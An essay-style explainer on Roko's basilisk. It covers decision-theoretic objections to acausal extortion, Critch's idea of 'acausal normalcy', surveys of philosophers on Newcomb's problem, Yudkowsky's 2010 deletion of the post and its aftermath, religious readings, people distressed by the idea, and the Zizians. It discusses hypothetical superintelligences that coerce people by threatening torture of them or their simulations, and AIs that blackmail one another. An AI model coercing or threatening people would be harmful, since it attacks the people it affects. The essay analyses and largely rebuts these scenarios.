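The basilisk is one of many possible gambles of this kind, so philosophers have looked for a general rule for rejecting them. One proposal is to bound utility, so that no outcome counts as more than a fixed number of times worse than giving up one's income. If the limit is 400 and the probability is 1/500, the expected harm is 0.8 times the loss of the donor's income, and she keeps her money. Raising the limit to 1,000 makes the expected harm twice that loss, and she gives, so her decision depends on where the limit is set. Any limit also implies indifference to harm beyond it, so someone whose scale reached its limit at a million victims would see no reason to spare another million.

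A friend who had shared rooms with Roko in Oxford said in the December 2010 thread that neither of them favoured huge sacrifices in situations like Pascal's mugging. He recommended Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each moral theory gets influence in proportion to how probable a person thinks it is. Someone who gave 10 per cent to utilitarianism and 90 per cent to egoism might donate part of their income to existential risk research and otherwise live selfishly. Utilitarianism couldn't dictate all their choices just because the number of lives at stake was enormous. This is a good answer to Roko's 10<sup>50</sup> lives. It is less help to a donor who fears for herself, because egoism also gives her a reason to avoid torture.

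People can also ignore chances below some threshold. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 had roughly that chance of dying within a day and disregarded it. Roko's 1/500 is well above this. Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A person who ignores a thousand independent risks of one in 20,000 each is ignoring a nearly 5 per cent chance that at least one of them will happen.

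The economist Robin Hanson suggested a probability penalty for claims of great influence. A mugger might claim that one person's five dollars will settle the fate of N people. At most about one person in N can be in that position, so the chance of being that person should be about one in N, which cancels the size of the stakes. For Roko's 10<sup>50</sup> lives, the penalty reduces the expected benefit to about one life. In 2013 Yudkowsky pointed out that a strict follower of this rule would still disbelieve the mugger after he had torn open the sky, because no sensory evidence could overcome such odds. The penalty also doesn't apply to a threat to torture only the donor, since that threat gives her no influence over anyone else.

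Finally, a person can refuse all such demands as a policy, because if others learn that she pays, they will make more of them. Threats are easy to invent, and she can give away her whole income only once. As before, the difficulty is that a singleton might ignore her policy. With p<sub>1</sub> at 1/500 and H at 1,000,000, refusing is better than giving only if she is more than 99.95 per cent sure that the singleton would spare her because of the policy.

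Every rule that lets a donor reject the gamble therefore has some drawback. She may reasonably find it easier to accept an untidy theory of choice than to give away her income because of the most frightening story she has heard. RationalWiki makes a similar point in noting that decision theories aren't binding on humans.

### Many distant agents

In a passage quoted at length in Raemon's *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Andrew Critch argues that acausal dealings, if they happen at all, probably involve a great many civilizations, and that focusing on a single partner is a poor way to take part. A civilization that makes paperclips to please one distant trader would do better to make something that many traders value, so that many reward it. This reason to doubt the threat doesn't rely on rival punishers cancelling out.

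Critch goes further and describes an acausal society, whose members also decide which trades to tolerate. They can reason about which norms most of them would accept, and refuse to deal with anyone who breaks those norms. He calls the result "acausal normalcy" and thinks moral philosophy is the closest humanity has come to working it out. His main candidates for these norms concern respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, which others should cross only with consent.

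Extortion obviously violates such a norm. Suppose Roko's singleton would gain 20 by threatening donors, but a thousand distant agents would each respond by withholding trade worth 0.1 to it. It would lose 100 to gain 20, so it would leave the donors alone. Unlike the appeal to rival punishers, this argument gives a reason for the probabilities to tilt in one direction, because most agents could be somebody's victim and so have a reason to support a norm against extortion.

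The argument depends on many distant agents existing and being able to predict one another, which nobody has established. It also depends on the singleton wanting something from them. An agent that expected never to meet its equal might not care about an embargo. The shared norms also might not protect donors. Human societies condemn extortion, but they also punish free riders on common projects, and a singleton might describe its victims that way. Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically.

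Raemon calls the topic unsettled but finds the picture reassuring, and compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some of them friendly. One anxious reader had the opposite reaction, because agreements that need no simulations seemed to make taking part easier. A donor's vague idea of a singleton is still not enough to take part.

### Extortion between AIs

That defence protects humans because they are such poor predictors. A commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion of humans by AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about what would happen once advanced AIs existed, whether or not they shared human values. Two superintelligences might model each other well enough for one to tell whether the other would carry out a threat. The victim would then give in only if the threat was real, which, by the earlier calculation, makes punishment worthwhile.

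An AI that cared about people could be especially vulnerable to blackmail. A distant AI that wanted more paperclips might threaten to create and torture billions of human minds unless the friendly AI turned part of its own territory into paperclips. This threat wouldn't work on an AI that was indifferent to human suffering. The friendly AI could commit to refusing every such demand, but if the other AI had committed to carrying out its threats, refusal might lead to the torture the friendly AI wanted to prevent.

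Norms of the kind Critch describes would have their best chance among superintelligences, which could work them out and enforce them. The norms might still fail, and the commenter thought that fully understanding the issue would require solving philosophical problems that people probably can't solve soon without a superintelligence's help. This uncertainty gives an AI's designers a reason to care how it responds to threats, but it gives a donor no reason to give in to one, because her own predictions won't improve when two machines learn to predict each other.

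## Who accepts the argument, and what happened after it was published

Hardly anyone who has written about Roko's argument in detail accepts it. There appears to be no published survey of philosophers or AI researchers on the argument itself, so the evidence comes from LessWrong's users and from surveys on related questions. Most of the first commenters rejected the argument in 2010, and LessWrong's editors think scepticism has only grown since then. Even *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a rare defence from April 2026, begins by conceding that LessWrong seems to have reached a consensus that acausal extortion doesn't work on humans.

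The few attempts to count believers are informal. Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, reported that "only a few" people on the site seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon says he knows about 100 people who take acausal trade seriously without worrying about extortion, but he doesn't say how many he knows who do worry. Both remarks suggest that believers are a small minority even among people who accept the unusual decision theory behind the argument, though Gwern's implies that some exist.

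### What philosophers say about related questions

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, and 1,785 of the 7,685 they invited completed the questionnaire. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on LessWrong, breaks down the answers by specialism. On Newcomb's problem, the respondents divided as follows:

| Group | Number who answered | One box | Two boxes |
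|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |

Both options got a larger share than in 2009, partly because the new percentages leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem. The commentary's author, who favours one box, calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong". But they have studied the problem most, and they prefer two boxes by more than three to one. There are only 48 of them, so each accounts for about two percentage points.

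A philosopher who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and applies the same reasoning to the superintelligence will conclude that it gains nothing by punishing donors. But Bourget and Chalmers asked what the player should do, and a donor needs to know what the superintelligence would do. The same philosopher could still fear a superintelligence that somebody had built to take only one box.

Taking one box also does not commit anyone to believing in the basilisk. Followers of evidential decision theory take one box, but a singleton that reasoned as they do would see no point in punishing a donor once it knew she had kept her money. The 31 per cent therefore includes people who reject the threat for various reasons, and should not be treated as an estimate of how many philosophers accept Roko's argument.

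Another question in the survey is relevant to the threat to donors who die before the singleton exists. Of 1,016 philosophers, 54 per cent said that a person whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation would die, and 27 per cent said the person would survive. If the majority is right, a digital copy of a dead donor would be somebody else. Decision theorists seem more willing to identify with a copy. Of the 12 at the more selective departments, only one said the person would die, and five said the person would survive. The group is too small to show much, but it suggests that the specialists who reject the acausal link might not be the ones who reject the threat to a copy.

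### Different reasons for the same verdict

The people who developed timeless and functional decision theory also reject the threat. They appeal to the donor's ignorance and to a policy of resisting extortion, because their theories weaken the simpler objection that the punishment comes too late. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2014, when he wrote that most challenges to the orthodox view of the prisoner's dilemma are also challenges to "the first obvious reason why Roko's Basilisk would never work".

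People who become convinced of functional decision theory can therefore lose the most reassuring objection before they have understood the others. The April 2026 defence describes this happening to its author, who at first uneasily dismissed the basilisk for causal reasons, then found it made sense after learning about functional decision theory.

LessWrong's editors reply that nobody has formally shown that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail. They add that if timeless decision theory did give in, this would suggest that it wasn't the best theory of rational choice. This is a fair defence of the search for a better theory, but the agents people build might still follow a worse one.

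Roko no longer seems to think the argument is a reason to donate. By the end of 2010 he regretted learning about these ideas, and in 2020 he accepted the objection about rival punishers. In March 2025 Roko, whose surname is Mijic, debated the podcaster Liron Shapira for nearly two hours, including about twelve minutes on the basilisk. According to Shapira's summary in *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*, Roko thinks it will be easy to give AI the right goals, but that the chaos and fighting around the creation of superintelligence pose a high risk of catastrophe in the near term. He also thinks humanity would be in even more danger without AI. The title is poor evidence that Roko now approves of the basilisk, because Shapira wrote it and it ends in a question mark.

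### Yudkowsky deletes the post

Yudkowsky replied to the 2010 post within hours. He called Roko an idiot and wrote several sentences in capital letters. He said he was banning the post to spare people "horrible nightmares" and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone who thought about them in enough detail. He then deleted the post and all its comments and prohibited further discussion of the subject. He did not ban Roko, who deleted his own account soon afterwards.

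In the same reply, Yudkowsky also suggested that a friendly AI could deal with genuine acausal blackmail by cancelling out whatever people had done in response to it. If a hostile AI frightened someone into doing work worth 100 to it, the friendly AI would set it back by 100, so the hostile AI would gain nothing from the blackmail. This wouldn't help against Roko's singleton, because in that case the friendly AI is supposed to be the blackmailer.

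Four years later Yudkowsky explained himself on Reddit. He said he had been shocked that Roko believed his idea would make future AIs torture people for thinking of it, yet "promptly posted it to the public Internet". He denied ever believing that an AI based on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would behave as Roko described, but he worried that somebody might repair the idea into a variant that worked. He saw no benefit to readers in learning about any of the variants, so he thought even a slight risk was reason enough to delete the post.

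Yudkowsky compared the situation to "BLIT", the story that inspired the basilisk's name. Its villains use computer guidance to paint a deadly image on walls without seeing it, and its heroes try to remove it. He argued that, by Roko's own standards, Roko had behaved like the painters.

Yudkowsky gave this account after years of ridicule, so he had an obvious reason to play down his original alarm. But it fits his 2010 reply fairly well, since there too he wrote mostly about distant blackmailers in general and not about Roko's particular AI. He had also written that a person has to be very clever to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and readers who saw this next to a deleted post could easily conclude that he believed the argument. He later admitted that he should have made it clear that he didn't.

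### How the ban made the argument famous

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage about the argument to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor wrote that the idea was so horrible that Yudkowsky had to delete every mention of it to protect people's sanity, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The passage grew into a separate article, which was the main source on the affair for several years. LessWrong's users knew more about the argument, but they couldn't discuss it on their own site.

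In July 2014 *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which said that at least some members of LessWrong believed all the assumptions the basilisk needed. According to LessWrong's editors, neither Auerbach nor the writers who repeated this claim offered any evidence for it except the site's moderation of the topic. The editors were defending their own site, but their objection is reasonable. A moderator may delete a post because he believes it, because it upsets people or because he fears how others will interpret it, so the deletion is little evidence of what other users think.

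Rob Bensinger, who worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a correction and a new wiki page on LessWrong in October 2015. The ban, which lasted about five years, had ended by then. He pointed out that users had rejected the argument, and that Roko had offered it as a reason not to build such an AI. RationalWiki called the basilisk an argument "used" to persuade people to donate, but Bensinger could find no example of anyone using it that way. He thought other publications had picked up the claim from RationalWiki, including *Business Insider*, which told readers that the robots would kill them if they didn't help.

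By 2015 the story was also spreading in popular culture. That year the singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video. Elon Musk thought of the same pun in 2018, found that she had used it first and contacted her, and they became a couple. A 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror* referred to the basilisk. IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk* presents it as a banned thought experiment that readers might regret learning about, so the ban still draws attention to the idea.

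### Whether deleting the post was reasonable

Yudkowsky's case depends on his claim that the post had no benefits. But Roko meant it as a warning about a proposed design for AI, and if he was right, the designers needed to hear it. He could have raised the problem privately, since he was an intern at the Institute that hoped to build the AI. Someone who finds a security flaw in a bank's software can tell the bank before telling the public, and Roko had even more reason to start privately because he thought the flaw he had found would lead to torture.

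Users argued about this comparison when LessWrong reopened the subject. One defended Yudkowsky by saying that German nuclear power stations train even their office staff to avoid paper cuts, to encourage a general culture of safety. A critic replied that careful engineers ask many outsiders to test their code, whereas a ban leaves the mistakes for one person to find. The first user answered that publishing a dangerous idea is more like running untested code on a system that mustn't fail. He was right about ideas that harm anyone who understands them, but the critic's method is better for an idea that merely seems dangerous, because people need to examine it to find out that it's harmless.

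The way Yudkowsky deleted the post is harder to defend. Bensinger argued that if somebody might repair the argument, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by shouting at Roko in public, and that if nobody could, banning it for years was a poor way to teach people about real hazards. In his paper on information hazards, Nick Bostrom notes that the best response is often to behave as though the hazard didn't exist. Yudkowsky has since said that he acted "very foolishly" when he yelled at Roko and deleted the post, and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reports that he called the removal a huge mistake.

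Banning discussion of the argument may well have been worse than doing nothing. If a thousand people had read the original post without the ban, and one in a hundred had lost sleep over it, that would have been ten people. If publicity from the ban brought in a million readers, and only one in ten thousand lost sleep, that would be a hundred. Nobody knows the real figures, but the ban clearly increased the number of readers. It also kept the people best able to explain the objections from doing so on the site where worried readers were most likely to look for help.

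Suppressing information can work. One commenter noted that people hear about censorship only when it goes wrong, and gave the example of a Reddit technology forum where a program removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. If Yudkowsky had removed Roko's post quietly and written to him in private, the post might now be as obscure as most blog posts from 2010.

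Another reader objected in 2019 that keeping an idea secret makes sense only if nobody else will think of it and nothing can be done about the danger. The second condition is too strict, because secrecy can also give people time to prepare a defence. The first condition was a problem for Yudkowsky, because people at the Institute had been discussing similar ideas before Roko posted his. There was a reasonable case for deleting the post in the first few hours, when few people had seen it. Once RationalWiki was describing the argument publicly, the ban could no longer keep it secret and mainly prevented LessWrong's users from answering it.

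### The basilisk as a religious idea

The anthropologist Beth Singler published the main academic study of the basilisk, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, in 2018. She treats it as an example of implicit religion, the scholarly term for commitments that take a religious form among people who may not consider themselves religious. She studied how people received the idea as well as Roko's reasoning, and her sources include Robert Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* and Reddit threads and blog posts about the basilisk.

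The argument resembles religion in that an all-powerful judge punishes people after death for failing in a duty they knew about, and spares those who never heard of it. Christian theologians have long debated a similar question about people who lived and died without hearing the gospel. Auerbach went further in *Slate* and compared the singularity, which Yudkowsky and many of the site's users expected, to the arrival of a machine God.

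Singler's approach helps explain why the story spread so easily among people who had no interest in decision theory. It can't show whether the argument is sound, since a claim may resemble a religious doctrine and still be true. The comparison with religion also fits the retellings better than the original, because Roko concluded that people should make sure his singleton never existed, whereas believers generally hope that their god exists.

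### People who were frightened

Roko's post mentioned only one person with nightmares. According to *Slate*, Yudkowsky said that Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. The 2010 exchange that LessWrong reproduces mentions neither several victims nor any breakdowns. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post from July 2026, still quotes the stronger claim in an attack on people who worry about superintelligence, even though the same passage acknowledges that some of them don't believe in any version of the basilisk.

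Better evidence of distress comes from LessWrong's moderators. Raemon says that about once a month they get a new user who is worried about Roko's basilisk or some other form of acausal extortion. That count includes only people who post about it on LessWrong, and others may worry in silence or write elsewhere. Some of those who post may also have been anxious before they heard of the argument. The moderators' experience shows that the fear is real and recurrent, but not how common it is among the many people who have come across the idea.

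Explanations rarely seem to help. In Raemon's experience, people who get an answer to one version of the threat come back with another version that the answer didn't cover. He thinks many of them are caught in a loop where seeking reassurance keeps the anxiety going. One reader told him they had been thinking about the subject for ten months and couldn't find a satisfying way to let go of it.

Raemon recommends sleep, exercise and time with friends, and suggests asking a friend for one or two serious conversations about the subject, aimed at moving on. If someone has been anxious about it for more than a month, he would bet there is at least a 30 per cent chance that depression or an anxiety disorder is involved, and he advises them to consider seeing a psychiatrist. He presents all this as guesswork, because he has never watched anyone go from very worried to not worried. A commenter added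 that a therapist can treat the anxiety without understanding acausal trade.

Fear can also affect what people do. The April 2026 author wrote in a comment that, because of the basilisk, they wouldn't help to make AI safe even if they could. This is only one person, but the effect is the reverse of what Roko described, because his singleton was supposed to frighten people into reducing existential risk.

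### Ziz LaSota

In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Ziz LaSota, whose associates the press calls the Zizians, had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. She wrote on her blog that she had come to expect that if she kept trying to save the world, every unfriendly AI would join a coalition to torture her "until the end of the universe".

LaSota's fear was almost the opposite of Roko's threat. Roko's singleton punishes people who do too little to protect humanity, whereas LaSota feared punishment for doing too much, by AIs that would lose if she succeeded. A donor who gave away all her income to satisfy Roko's singleton would make herself a target for the coalition LaSota feared. People now use the word "basilisk" for both threats, although each is a reason to doubt the other.

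According to accounts of the group, its members also believed in never giving in to threats, whatever the consequences, and connected this principle with timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say that one should always refuse, since a follower of functional decision theory pays a blackmailer who predicts badly enough. Refusing also doesn't protect anyone from a landlord or a court that enforces the same rules against everyone.

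Anna Salamon, by then the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, told the newspaper that she saw a broader danger in the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody. She considered this belief already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Many people who hold some version of it have never worried about the basilisk.

Prosecutors have charged people associated with the group over killings in California and Vermont in January 2025. Police in Maryland arrested LaSota in February 2025 on charges that included trespassing and firearms offences, and a federal grand jury indicted her that June on a charge of possessing firearms and ammunition as a fugitive. Neither of LaSota's cases included an accusation that she killed anyone or depended on her beliefs about future AIs.
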